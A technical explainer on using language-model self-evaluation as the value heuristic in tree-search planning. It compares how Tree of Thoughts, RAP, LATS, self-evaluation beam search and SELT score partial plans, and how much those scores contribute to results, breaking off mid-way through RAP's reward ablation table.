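# Language-model self-evaluation as the value heuristic in tree-search planning

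## What is a value heuristic in tree search?

Tree search is a way of solving problems that take several steps. A program lists possible first steps, then possible second steps after each of those, and so on, building a tree of partial solutions until one is complete and correct. The branches multiply with every step, so for most interesting problems the program cannot examine them all. It needs a heuristic, which is an estimate of which partial solutions are worth pursuing. A value heuristic gives each partial solution a number for how likely it is to end in success.

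Chess programs have worked on this principle for decades, and since 2023 researchers have also applied it to language models. A language model, called the proposer, suggests next steps, and an evaluator, which may or may not be a language model, scores the partial plans. If one model fills both roles under different prompts, that is self-evaluation, and the score is a self-assigned value. Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS are the best-known designs of this kind. How much harm a wrong score does depends on what the search uses it for.

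### One puzzle as a tree

Game of 24 is small enough to show all the parts of a tree search. The player must combine four given numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the game, and one of its examples uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. A solution takes three steps: 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10; then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6; then 4 × 6 = 24.

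A state is the problem plus any steps taken so far, such as 13 − 9 = 4. Each possible step from a state is a branch to a new state. With four numbers, there are 36 possible first steps (six pairs, with six ways to combine each pair if both orders of subtraction and division count). Each first step can be followed by 18 second steps, and each of those by 6 third steps, which makes 3,888 complete sequences.

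A computer can check 3,888 sums in an instant, so this puzzle doesn't need a heuristic. Language-model agents face a harder problem because their steps are usually pieces of text. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, points out that the number of possible next steps grows exponentially with step length, so an agent can sample only a handful, and each sample requires a call to the model.

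Some branches cannot lead to a solution. For example, the step 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. Pruning means dropping a state and all its possible continuations without exploring them. Backtracking means returning to an earlier state to try a different branch. A model that writes out its solution in a single pass has no procedure for either, which hurt GPT-4's results in 2023. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of its single-pass attempts with written intermediate steps had already failed after the first step, or about three words.

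### Value, heuristic and goal test

The value of a state is the probability of success if a given proposer continues from it. In symbols, for a state s and a proposer π,

V(s) = P(success | s, π).

The definition of a state's value has to include the proposer, because the same state can have different values for different proposers. Suppose the numbers 4, 4 and 10 are left and the target is 24. Ten different states can follow, and only one of them (4 and 6) can still reach 24. Those two numbers can give six different results, one of which is 24. A proposer that picks at random among the distinct outcomes therefore succeeds with probability 1/10 × 1/6, or 1/60. For a proposer that is good at arithmetic, the same state has a value close to 1. The state with 10, 13 and 13 has a value of 0 for every proposer, because 24 can't be reached from it.

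Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, usually defines value as expected reward. The two definitions agree in Game of 24. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) classes the game among tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the average of such a reward is the frequency of success. The definitions differ only when a task gives partial credit, as the online-shopping benchmark WebShop does.

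The true value of a state is unknown until the search ends, so the search uses a heuristic to estimate it. A separate goal test checks whether a finished plan succeeds. For Game of 24, a few lines of code can confirm that the expression equals 24 and uses each input once. Sharon distinguishes the heuristic from the goal test and notes that some earlier accounts of Tree of Thoughts conflated them.

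If the search runs a sound goal test before it answers, a bad heuristic can do only limited harm. An overrated state wastes model calls, and an underrated one may cost the search its solution, but no wrong equation gets through. That is one reason why Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recommend tree search mainly for tasks with a reliable check at the end or a very accurate evaluator along the way. (Creative writing has no such check, and there the model's judgement may have to serve as the goal test too.)

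In classical search, a heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal. The A* algorithm ranks states by g + h, the cost so far plus the estimated cost still to come. In Sharon's example with toy blocks, a three-move plan that reaches the goal scores 3 + 0 = 3, while a three-move plan that still needs one more move scores 3 + 1 = 4, so A* puts the first plan ahead. If h is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost, A* can guarantee the lowest-cost solution. Most language-model agents instead use a likelihood of success, where higher is better. Taking the negative logarithm of a likelihood turns it into a cost, but doesn't preserve the guarantee, because the model may underestimate a good state's chance of success and so overestimate its remaining cost.

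### What the search does with the number

Breadth-first search goes through the tree level by level. In its pure form it keeps every state, which soon takes too much computation, so agents add a width limit b (also called beam search). At each level the proposer suggests steps from every surviving state, the evaluator scores all the new states, and the search keeps the b best and deletes the rest. Yao and colleagues set b to 5 for Game of 24. The work then grows in proportion to the depth of the tree instead of exponentially, but the search can't recover a deleted state. Suppose the state 4, 4, 10 comes sixth on the first level. The search can now find the same equation only by taking the steps in the other order, starting with 10 − 4 = 6, if the resulting state was kept. Yao and colleagues' published procedure ends by writing out the answer from the highest-scoring final state, so the heuristic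 picks the answer as well as the route. The experimenters check the arithmetic only afterwards, when they count successes.

Depth-first search follows the most promising state downwards until it has a finished plan, then backtracks and tries the alternatives. It prunes any state whose score is at or below a threshold and returns to the parent. Yao and colleagues used this for small crosswords, which take five to ten steps.

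Pruning with a width limit depends only on the order of the scores, so an evaluator that rates every state 0.3 too high still prunes the same states. Pruning with a threshold depends on the scores' actual values. With a cut-off of 0.5, an evaluator that never scores a state below 0.6 prunes nothing, and one that never scores a state above 0.4 prunes everything, including the solution. Sharon similarly argues that threshold pruning cannot bound the number of branches and may fail to prune at all when the scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often such states succeed.

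Monte Carlo tree search spreads its effort unevenly, and keeps revising where the effort goes. It repeats a cycle of four phases, which *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) lays out as follows:

- Selection: starting from the root, the search walks down the existing tree to a part that warrants more effort.
- Expansion: it can add one or more new states there.
- Simulation: it obtains an estimate of the value of what it has just reached.
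- Backpropagation: it carries that estimate back up the path and updates every state along the way.

*Scaling Monte Carlo Tree Search on Intel Xeon Phi* (2015) explains that in basic programs for the board games Hex and Go, simulation meant playing the game to its end with random moves. Versions with neural networks can skip the playout and use the network's estimate instead, so *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, calls the third phase evaluation. A language model's estimate can be used in the same way.

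Most of the subtlety is in the selection phase. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each fork the search moves to the child state with the highest

V(s) + w·sqrt(ln N(parent) / N(s)).

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LATS, uses the rule in this form. V(s) is the average of the results passed back through the state so far, and it steers the search towards branches that have done well. N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(parent) counts visits to its parent. The square root is therefore large when the search has visited a state's siblings much more than the state itself, and it shrinks as visits to the state accumulate. The weight w sets how much the square root counts relative to V(s).

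Suppose a parent has ten visits and two children. Child A has eight visits and an average of 0.6, and child B has two visits and an average of 0.4. With w = 1, the rule gives A a score of 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and B a score of 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search chooses B despite its lower average. With w = 0.2, the scores are 0.71 and 0.61, so the search chooses A. If the search visits B and the result r is 0, backpropagation computes the new average as (old average × (N − 1) + r) / N, where N includes the new visit. B's average drops to (0.4 × 2 + 0) / 3 = 0.27.

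Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) derives the rule from the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that looks best, but must also keep trying the others in case early bad luck has hidden a better one. Because the logarithm keeps growing, the rule never abandons a branch, unlike a width limit. The paper also proves that, for problems of bounded length with bounded rewards, the probability of choosing a wrong first move goes to zero as the number of iterations grows.

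The proof covers rewards that come from the problem itself. If an evaluator's scores replace those rewards, further iterations can at best bring the averages closer to the evaluator's typical score for a branch, which may differ from the branch's true value. Sharon adds that such convergence proofs assume estimates that stabilize under repeated sampling, which a language model's outputs may not do.

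Monte Carlo tree search has to return to earlier states repeatedly, which in many settings requires a simulator. Language models remove this obstacle for many tasks because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, the earlier text can be pasted back into the prompt. Among the agents that Sharon surveyed, those for shallow puzzles such as Game of 24 typically used width-limited search, while those for longer tasks such as crosswords and programming typically used depth-first or Monte Carlo search.

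### Where the number comes from

All of these procedures can use a number from any source. Historically there were two main sources, the first being a programmer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with an evaluation function that its designers had built for chess. Three of those designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), list this "complex evaluation function" among the causes of Deep Blue's success, alongside a special-purpose chip, massive parallelism and a database of grandmaster games. Building such a function takes expert labour, and it is of no use outside chess.

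AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned its heuristic from the outcomes of games. Experts had long found Go positions hard to score by rule. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes a "value network" that evaluates them instead, trained to predict the winner of games that the program's own move-choosing network had played against itself. The quantity it predicts is very nearly value as defined above, with the move-choosing network as the proposer. In AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, the network outputs a value v for a position, the game runs to its end and yields a winner z, and training over many games adjusts the network to reduce the error between v and z (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024).

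Yao and colleagues proposed using a language model as a third source of value heuristics. The prompt contains the state and a request to judge its prospects, and the model reasons briefly before it answers. It may try a quick continuation (5, 5 and 14 work because they add up to 24) or use common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). The agents differ in how they turn the answer into a score. Yao and colleagues say the judgements need only be approximately helpful, and expect them to be more flexible than programmed rules and to need less data than learned heuristics.

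Using a language model to evaluate its own search states requires no additional training. The same evaluator can handle arithmetic, crosswords or essay plans with a change of prompt, so people can apply the method to any domain they can describe in words. Zhou and colleagues chose it for LATS to avoid training a value function over language. Wei and colleagues also list among its advantages that it depends less on outside data and leaves no second model to maintain.

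Language-model self-evaluation omits the step of correcting predictions against outcomes. Sharon classes model-stated scores and trained value networks together as "learned evaluation", since both come from fitting to data rather than from calculation over an explicit model of the domain. The grouping is fair with respect to guarantees, because neither kind is admissible by construction, but the two are fitted to different data. AlphaGo's value network was trained on the results of the games whose positions it evaluated. A language model is trained on a great deal of text, and often also on people's ratings or solved problems, which may well make its judgements informative. But the basic method does not fit its scores to how often the proposer succeeds from similar states. When the model rates a state "7 out of 10", the true success rate may be seven in ten or three in ten, and finding out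 requires measurement.

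## How do Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS score partial plans?

Checking a model's rating of a partial plan against results requires knowing what the model was prompted to judge and how a program turned its reply into a number. Self-evaluation methods differ a lot on both. The model may be prompted to judge whether the goal is still within reach or whether the latest step was right. The program may read a written verdict or the probability that the model gives to a single word.

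### Tree of Thoughts: verdicts and votes

In Game of 24, the prompts represent a state as the list of numbers left. In response to the proposer's prompt, GPT-4 lists several possible next steps in one reply, each with the numbers that would remain. The evaluator's prompt then has the model judge whether each new list, such as 4, 4 and 10, can reach 24. The model's reply ends with "sure", "impossible" or a middle verdict, which Yao and colleagues call "maybe" in their paper and "likely" in their code.

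A language model can judge the same state differently each time, so the Tree of Thoughts code collects three verdicts on each state. It scores each "sure" as 20, each "likely" as 1 and each "impossible" as 0.001, then adds the scores. Two "sure" verdicts and one "likely" therefore total 41. Yao and colleagues describe these values as ad hoc in a code comment.

These totals are not probabilities, and the search uses them only to rank states and keep the best five. Three verdicts can combine in ten ways, and the map ranks the combinations first by the number of "sure" verdicts and then by the number of "likely" ones. A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts (20.002) therefore beats a state with three "likely" verdicts (3). Replacing the 20 with 4 or 1,000 would leave the ranking unchanged, but replacing it with 2 would reverse the order of those two states. Ranking by "sure" verdicts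 first is reasonable in this game, because a "sure" ought to come with an equation that works.

When only one number is left, a last step writes out the full equation, and the model is given a different prompt to judge whether the equation is correct. The evaluator therefore also stands in for the goal test during the search.

Tree of Thoughts uses the verdicts differently for crosswords, where a state is a 5 × 5 grid with some words filled in. The model proposes words for the remaining clues and states its confidence in each, and the depth-first search tries the most confident proposals first. The evaluator then judges whether any word can still fit each unfilled clue, given the letters already in place. If it judges any clue "impossible", the search prunes the state.

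Under that strict rule, if the model wrongly rejected 5% of fillable clues, each independently, a correct grid with eight clues left would have a 0.95^8, or about 66%, chance of being kept. Rare words caused such errors. For example, GPT-4 mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

For creative writing, the evaluator compares states instead of rating them one at a time. The task is to write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. The model drafts five plans, then compares them and votes for the most promising one five times. The program keeps the winning plan and repeats the procedure with five passages written from it. A vote count is meaningful only within the group that produced it, since a plan with three votes against weak rivals may be worse than a plan with one vote against strong rivals. Monte Carlo tree search compares and averages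 scores across the tree, so votes would not suit it.

### RAP: one model in three roles

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) was introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023). It uses the same language model to propose an action, predict the resulting state, and help rate the action. The paper calls the model a "world model" when it is used to predict states.

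In one worked example from their prompt for maths problems, Mohamed is 60, Kody was half his age four years ago, and the task is to find Kody's age now. An action is a sub-question, such as how old Mohamed was four years ago. The world model answers 56, and the new state includes that value. Two more sub-questions give 28 for Kody's age then and 32 for his age now. Nothing outside the model checks these values. If the world model had answered 64 instead, the mistake would have become part of the state, and the evaluator would have rated every later step in light of it.

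Hao and colleagues describe four kinds of reward for a step:

- Action likelihood is the logarithm of the probability with which the model, as proposer, produces the action. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives −3.0.
- State confidence applies where the world model has to answer a question. The program samples several answers and takes the share of the most common one, so seven identical answers out of ten give 0.7.
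- Self-evaluation puts a question to the model, such as "Is this reasoning step correct?" The reward is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes".
- Task-specific heuristics are rules that a programmer adds, such as counting how many of the goal's conditions a state meets.

Of RAP's rewards, only the probability of "Yes" is a judgement by the model. Action likelihood and state confidence also come from the model, but they measure what it tends to write, and it can write the same wrong answer every time.

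The mix of signals in the reward depends on the task. In the logic puzzles of the PrOntoQA benchmark, a state is the fact under consideration and an action applies a rule to it. The reward is self-evaluation alone, and the prompt includes a few labelled examples of good and bad steps.

RAP's best-known planning task is Blocksworld, in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. In the main experiments on this task, RAP combines action likelihood with the number of goal conditions met, rather than using self-evaluation, and adds a very large reward when a state meets all the conditions. Hao and colleagues observe that action likelihood is a good guide when few steps remain but is less reliable when the goal is distant. The program checks the goal conditions against the state that the model has predicted, so a wrong prediction could trigger the large reward.

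For maths, the reward combines self-evaluation with state confidence:

r = h^α × c^(1−α).

Here h is the model's rating of how helpful the sub-question is, c is the state confidence, and α sets their relative weight. The reward is a weighted geometric mean, which penalises unequal scores more than an ordinary average does. With α = 0.5, a helpfulness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.4 give a reward of 0.6, the square root of 0.36. If the confidence falls to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.3, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. A step therefore scores low if either its sub-question is unhelpful or its answer is unreliable.

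The reward rates a single step, but the search needs a value for a whole branch. RAP calculates it as

Q(s, a) = max avg(r_t, …, r_l),

which is the highest average reward along any explored path that begins with action a in state s. Suppose a step earns 0.6. One continuation earns 0.8 and then 0.7, so that path averages 0.7. Another continuation earns 0.3 and stops, so that path averages 0.45. Q is 0.7, whereas averaging over the two paths would give 0.575.

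Hao and colleagues average the rewards along a path because a sum would favour plans with more steps. Taking the maximum makes the rule optimistic, because finding a path that the model scores higher raises Q, while finding lower-scoring paths never reduces it.

RAP also uses the ratings when it simulates the rest of a plan. The model proposes several actions at each step, and the simulation follows the one with the highest reward. This reward leaves out state confidence, because sampling repeated answers at every step would take a lot of computation. In maths, the simulation therefore chooses actions by their helpfulness rating alone. RAP also uses quick ratings of this kind as provisional values for untried actions, which influences the order in which it tries them.

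After a fixed number of iterations (10 or 20 in the first Blocksworld tests), RAP can choose a plan by following the highest Q values down from the root, taking the most visited complete plan, or taking the path with the highest reward from any iteration. Hao and colleagues found that the highest-reward path often worked best. In maths, nothing tests the answer during the search, so the search maximises a score based only on the model's ratings and the agreement among its own outputs. RAP can also pool maths answers from several iterations instead of relying on one path.

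### Scoring inside a beam

*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) also takes the score from the probability of a single token (a word or part of one), but uses it in a search that keeps only k states at each step. A state is the question plus the reasoning steps so far. For maths, these steps are often lines of a Python program that a computer runs at the end. From each of the k states, the model samples n possible next steps (16 in the main experiments). The same model, under a different prompt, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the latest step is correct. The score C is the probability it gives to option A, that the step is correct. Xie and colleagues chose the multiple-choice format to get better-calibrated probabilities.

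Reading a probability this way yields a fine-grained number from one short reply, whereas three verdicts in Tree of Thoughts can produce only ten different totals. But it requires access to the model's token probabilities, while a written verdict works with any model that returns text.

The search multiplies the scores of all the steps in a plan:

E = product over steps of P^λ × C^(1−λ).

P is the probability with which the proposer generated the step, so E combines how likely the model is to write a step with how correct it rates that step. Suppose λ = 0.5 and there are two candidate first steps. The first has P = 0.6 and an evaluator score of C = 0.4, which gives E = 0.49. The second has P = 0.3 and C = 0.9, which gives E = 0.52. The second step ranks higher because its higher C outweighs its lower P.

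Because E is a product, one poor step counts against a plan for the rest of the search. RAP would average correctness scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 to get 0.67, but their product is 0.16.

Tree of Thoughts keeps the highest-scoring states, whereas Xie and colleagues draw the k survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ). The randomness gives a good state some chance of surviving a bad score. Lowering τ, called the temperature, favours high scores more strongly. If only one of the two candidates above can survive, the higher-scoring one is chosen with a probability of 51% at τ = 0.5 and 95% at τ = 0.01. As τ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary beam search. The program can also lower τ from step to step, so that early choices are more random than late ones.

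### LATS: scoring after the environment responds

An agent that searches Wikipedia or shops online gets an observation back after each action. In LATS, a state consists of the task, the actions so far and these observations. At each expansion, the model samples several actions, usually five, and the environment carries them out. The evaluator scores the new states only after the observations arrive, so if the agent has searched for a magazine, the score can reflect whether the right article turned up. Zhou and colleagues consider this timing the key difference from the scoring in Tree of Thoughts.

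The evaluator's prompt asks the model to analyse the attempt in detail and then to end with the line "Thus the correctness score is s", where s is a whole number from 1 to 10. LATS combines this score with a measure of agreement:

V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s).

LM(s) is the model's score for the state, and SC(s), for self-consistency, is higher when the proposer picks the same action repeatedly from the same state. Suppose the evaluator gives a state 8 out of 10, so LM(s) is 0.8, and two of five samples contained the action that led to it, so SC(s) is 0.4. Zhou and colleagues set λ, the weight on LM(s), to 0.5 for Game of 24 and the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA, which gives this state a value of 0.6. They set λ to 0.8 for programming and WebShop, which gives 0.72.

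RAP's state confidence also measures agreement, but among answers to a fixed sub-question. LATS measures agreement on which action to take, and the right action may be an unusual one.

The ten-point score does not quite estimate the probability of success. Under the HotPotQA prompt, an unfinished attempt can count as correct if its thoughts and actions are correct so far. In an example in the WebShop prompt, a customer wants chips for under $30, the agent buys a pack for $100, and the purchase scores 5. That may be fair as partial credit, but the purchase has no chance of meeting every requirement.

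Checking whether a step is correct, as RAP does in logic and Xie and colleagues do throughout, similarly doesn't show whether the plan can still reach its goal. In the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic but makes 24 unreachable. An evaluator that checks only the arithmetic should give it the top score. In Tree of Thoughts, the model evaluates the remaining numbers, so a good evaluator should answer "impossible". In maths, RAP has the model judge whether a step is helpful, which is also closer to judging whether it can lead to a solution. Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a plan can be correct at every step and still miss the goal.

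#### Backpropagation in LATS

In LATS, the evaluator's score is only a state's starting value. The agent continues from the chosen state, preferring the highest-valued state at each level, until the attempt ends. The environment then returns a reward r, which backpropagation averages into the value of every state on the path. In Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode, each state's visit count starts at one, so the starting value counts as one visit. A state that starts at 0.6 and then receives rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 has a final value of (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4. RAP passes the model's own ratings back up the tree, so in maths and logic its backpropagation adds no outside evidence.

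On tasks with an all-or-nothing reward, however, the only outside evidence LATS passes back is a reward of zero, because the search stops as soon as an attempt succeeds. After m failed attempts through a state, its value is its starting value divided by m + 1. A state that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.3 after one failure and to 0.2 after two, which puts it below an untried sibling that started at 0.25. Failures move the search to other states, but the choice between two untried siblings still depends on their starting values.

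On programming tasks, each action is a complete program, so LATS skips the simulation and backpropagates the share of model-written tests that the program passes.

#### Written reflections

After a failed attempt, the model also writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try instead, based on the attempt and its final reward. In the sample reflection for the $100 chips, the model notes that the price exceeded the budget and suggests trying a different search phrase, then checking the results against the customer's requirements. LATS stores these reflections and adds them to later prompts for both the proposer and the evaluator.

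The reflections let the agent learn within a single search, without training, but they also make a state's score depend on when it is evaluated. The evaluator might give a state 8 early in the search and 4 after a reflection has warned against that approach, yet the search would keep both scores in the same tree and compare them by the same rule. The proposer and evaluator also read the same reflections, so a wrong one can mislead both. In WebShop, Zhou and colleagues found that the reflections were often too generic to be useful.

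### How the value competes with the visit count

RAP and LATS both choose branches by the UCT rule, which adds a larger bonus to a state's value the less often the state has been visited. For example, a WebShop search, where the reward can be a fraction, might use LATS's default exploration weight of w = 1 and have a parent state with 10 visits. Child A has a value of 0.6 after 6 visits, and child B has a value of 0.5 after 4.

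A: 0.6 + sqrt(ln 10 / 6) = 0.6 + 0.62 = 1.22

B: 0.5 + sqrt(ln 10 / 4) = 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26

The search explores B, but the margin is so narrow that the evaluator's initial score determines the choice. If that score had been two points lower, B's starting value would have been 0.16 lower (0.8 × 0.2). Spread over four visits, that takes 0.04 off B's average, which is just enough for the search to choose A instead. After forty visits, the same two points would take only 0.004 off the average.

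SELT, short for "Self-Evaluation LLM Tree Search", changes both parts of the rule. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed it for questions on which the agent gets no outside feedback, and tested it with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. A state is the question plus the reasoning so far. One version adds a sentence at each step, and another rewrites the whole response. Every state has at most two children.

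SELT has the model complete a partial plan and then rate the finished answer, and backpropagation carries the rating up the path. The program sorts answers from the whole tree into at most five groups by similarity of wording, and the model uses the highest-rated answer in each group as a reference when it rates a new one. Comparing new answers with ones the model has already rated highly could steady its ratings, but it could also entrench an early mistake.

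For the value half of the rule, Wu and colleagues use

(2μ + Q) / (2 + N),

where Q is the sum of the ratings passed back through the state, N is its number of visits, and μ is the average rating in the whole tree. The effect is to give every state two extra visits with an average result. If the tree's average is 0.5, a state with a single rating of 1.0 gets a value of 0.67. It needs many more high ratings to come close to 1. This protects the search against a single over-enthusiastic rating, which the maximum in RAP does not.

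In the exploration term, SELT replaces the parent's visit count inside the logarithm with the child's own. In the example above, with w = 1 and a tree average of 0.5, A now scores 0.575 + 0.546 = 1.12 and B scores 0.5 + 0.589 = 1.09, so the search selects A. With the larger constant that Wu and colleagues list as usual, equivalent to w = 2, B still scores higher, but by 0.01 instead of 0.18.

Wu and colleagues intended to make the search spend longer on the best child. They argue that the less-visited child still gets the larger bonus, but a child with one visit gets no bonus, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. More seriously, SELT can permanently abandon a branch after one low early rating, which the ordinary rule never does. A branch's bonus in SELT stays the same while the search explores other branches, so the search may never return to it unless its sibling's value falls.

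The balance between the rating and the bonus also depends on the rating scale, which Wu and colleagues don't specify. Ratings from 1 to 10 would far outweigh a bonus of about 0.5, but ratings from 0 to 1 would not.

After 100 search steps, SELT has two candidate answers. One comes from following the highest values down the tree, and the other is the group reference that the model selects as best. The program returns one of the two without using an external test.

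The table lists the designs by task where the scoring differs. It leaves out RAP's Blocksworld set-up, which does not use self-evaluation.

| Design and task | State | Question to the evaluator | Resulting number | Use in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | Numbers left | Can these numbers reach 24? | 20, 1 or 0.001 per verdict, summed over three verdicts | Keep the five highest at each level |
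| Tree of Thoughts, crosswords | Partly filled grid | Can a word still fit this clue? | None: one "impossible" is enough | Prune and backtrack |
| Tree of Thoughts, creative writing | Plan or passage | Which of these five is the most promising? | Votes out of five | Keep the winner |
| RAP, maths | Values found so far | Is this sub-question helpful? | Geometric mean of helpfulness and answer agreement | UCT, with the highest path average as the value |
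| RAP, logic | Current fact | Is this reasoning step correct? | Probability of "Yes" | UCT, with the highest path average as the value |
| Self-evaluation guided beam search | Question and steps so far | Is the latest step correct? | Probability of option A, combined with the proposer's probability and multiplied over steps | Random draw of k survivors that favours high scores |
| LATS | Task, actions and observations | How correct is this attempt, from 1 to 10? | Weighted sum of score and action agreement, later averaged with rewards | UCT |
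| SELT | Question and reasoning so far | How good is this finished answer beside the references? | Average rating, pulled towards the tree's average | UCT with a changed exploration bonus |

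## How much of the improvement comes from self-evaluation?

In 2023, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's success rate on Game of 24 from 4% to 74%. Not all of that gain can be attributed to self-evaluation. A tree search also generates much more text than a single attempt and keeps several options open. It may backtrack, and on some tasks it gets feedback on whether an attempt has failed. Each of these could raise the success rate even if the self-assigned values were useless.

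One way to separate the effects is to run the system again with one part removed, which is called an ablation. Another is to give a simpler method the same amount of computation. The papers that introduced Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS include some comparisons of both kinds, and the evaluator's contribution varies widely between tasks.

### Tree of Thoughts on Game of 24

Yao and colleagues used 100 relatively hard games. Their 4% baseline is chain of thought, where the model writes its intermediate steps in a single pass. They also gave simpler methods more attempts, sometimes with a check on whether an answer was correct.

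| Method | Games solved | Help from a correctness check |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% | None |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9% | None |
| One answer, revised up to 10 times | 27% | Shows whether to revise |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | Picks out a correct answer if there is one |
| Tree of Thoughts, width 1 | 45% | None |
| Tree of Thoughts, width 5 | 74% | None |

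The best of 100 chains is the most demanding comparison. A game counted as solved if any of the 100 chains was correct, while the published procedure for the tree returns an answer without such a check. The tree still solved 25 more games. Yao and colleagues report 5,500 output tokens per game for the tree and 6,700 for the chains, so the tree doesn't seem to have won by writing more. (Their cost figures fit badly with this, at $0.74 for the tree and $0.47 for the chains, so the tree may have used more computation than the token counts suggest.)

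At width 1, the search takes the highest-scoring step at each level and solves 45% of games. Keeping five states raises this to 74%.

Yao and colleagues did not report a run with random scores, but its success rate can be roughly estimated. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested proposers from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families on the same game. At each of the first two levels, fewer than 25% of the steps they proposed could still lead to 24. If a width-1 search picked randomly from such proposals, 24 would still be reachable after both levels at most 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the time. GPT-4 may well have proposed better steps. But for random picks to succeed 45% of the time, about two thirds of its proposals at each of those levels would have had to be ones that could still lead to 24, even if it never failed on the third step. The evaluator's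 choices therefore probably account for most of the gain at width 1.

Some of that evaluation is additional problem-solving. The evaluator's prompt encourages the model to try a few continuations, and when two or three numbers are left, a successful continuation completes the solution. Because the model computes in order to judge, the effects of extra computation and extra judgement are hard to separate here.

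#### Swapping the evaluator

Yao and colleagues also ran the search with the weaker GPT-3.5 as proposer, evaluator, or both. The search solved 74% of games with GPT-4 in both roles, 64% with GPT-4 as proposer and GPT-3.5 as evaluator, 31% with those roles reversed, and 19% with GPT-3.5 in both.

A weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 to 12 points, and a weaker proposer lowered it by 43 to 45. With 100 games per run, luck could explain part of a 10-point gap but not a 43-point gap. Yao and colleagues concluded that proposing steps is the bottleneck in this game.

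The experiment compares two evaluators with each other, and both may be far better than none, so the result doesn't show that the evaluator is unimportant. GPT-3.5's scores preserved most of GPT-4's success, which suggests that the evaluator need not be the same model as the proposer.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the proposer with a program that supplied good steps at a fixed rate. On Game of 24, an evaluator with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did almost no better than one with 8 billion. When they used language models as proposers, tree search helped a strong model a great deal (it solved 33.7% of games, against 3.5% with simpler prompting) but didn't help a weak one.

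### Crosswords and creative writing

In crosswords, the evaluator both helped and hindered the search. The full search filled in 60% of words correctly, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. When Yao and colleagues disabled pruning, the share of correct words fell to 41.5% and the search solved only one puzzle. When they removed backtracking instead, the share fell to 20%.

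Backtracking seems more valuable than pruning, but the run without backtracking was limited to 20 steps instead of 100, so the lower step limit may explain some of the drop in performance. The run without pruning still used some self-evaluation, because the search prioritized the words in which the model had stated the most confidence.

The full search visited correct boards in 7 of the 20 puzzles but returned a correct board in only 4. Its rule was to return the fullest board visited, or the first such board in a tie, so a wrong board filled in early could be returned instead of a correct one found later. The evaluator also sometimes judged rare words on a solved board to be impossible.

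Without pruning, the search found correct boards in 4 puzzles, though it returned only one of them. The search with pruning had failed to solve 3 of those 4 puzzles. So pruning made better use of the 100 steps overall, but it mistakenly cut off some solutions.

In the creative writing task, GPT-4 wrote the plans and passages, voted on them, and graded the results for coherence from 1 to 10. Tree search averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought. Because GPT-4 both chose and graded the passages, they could score well even if readers wouldn't prefer them.

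The human comparison partly addresses that worry. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of passages, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain of thought's in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. Excluding ties, the tree won about two thirds of the time. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

But tree search also produced more than four times as many tokens, and Yao and colleagues did not test choosing at random from the same number of drafts. Repeatedly revising a single draft scored 7.67, slightly higher than tree search. That method also uses self-evaluation, because the model decides when the passage is good enough, but it does not use search.

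Tree search added little on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. A simple version of tree search scored 90% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, compared with 86% for chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the scores were 83% and 82%. Each score is based on 100 questions.

### RAP

Hao and colleagues tested RAP's rewards in different combinations, which gives the most direct evidence on self-evaluation. On Blocksworld, with the model LLaMA-33B, the success rates were:

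| Rewards used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.14 |
| Number of goal conditions met | 0.21 |
| Action likelihood | 0.46 |
| Action likelihood and goal conditions | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.91 |

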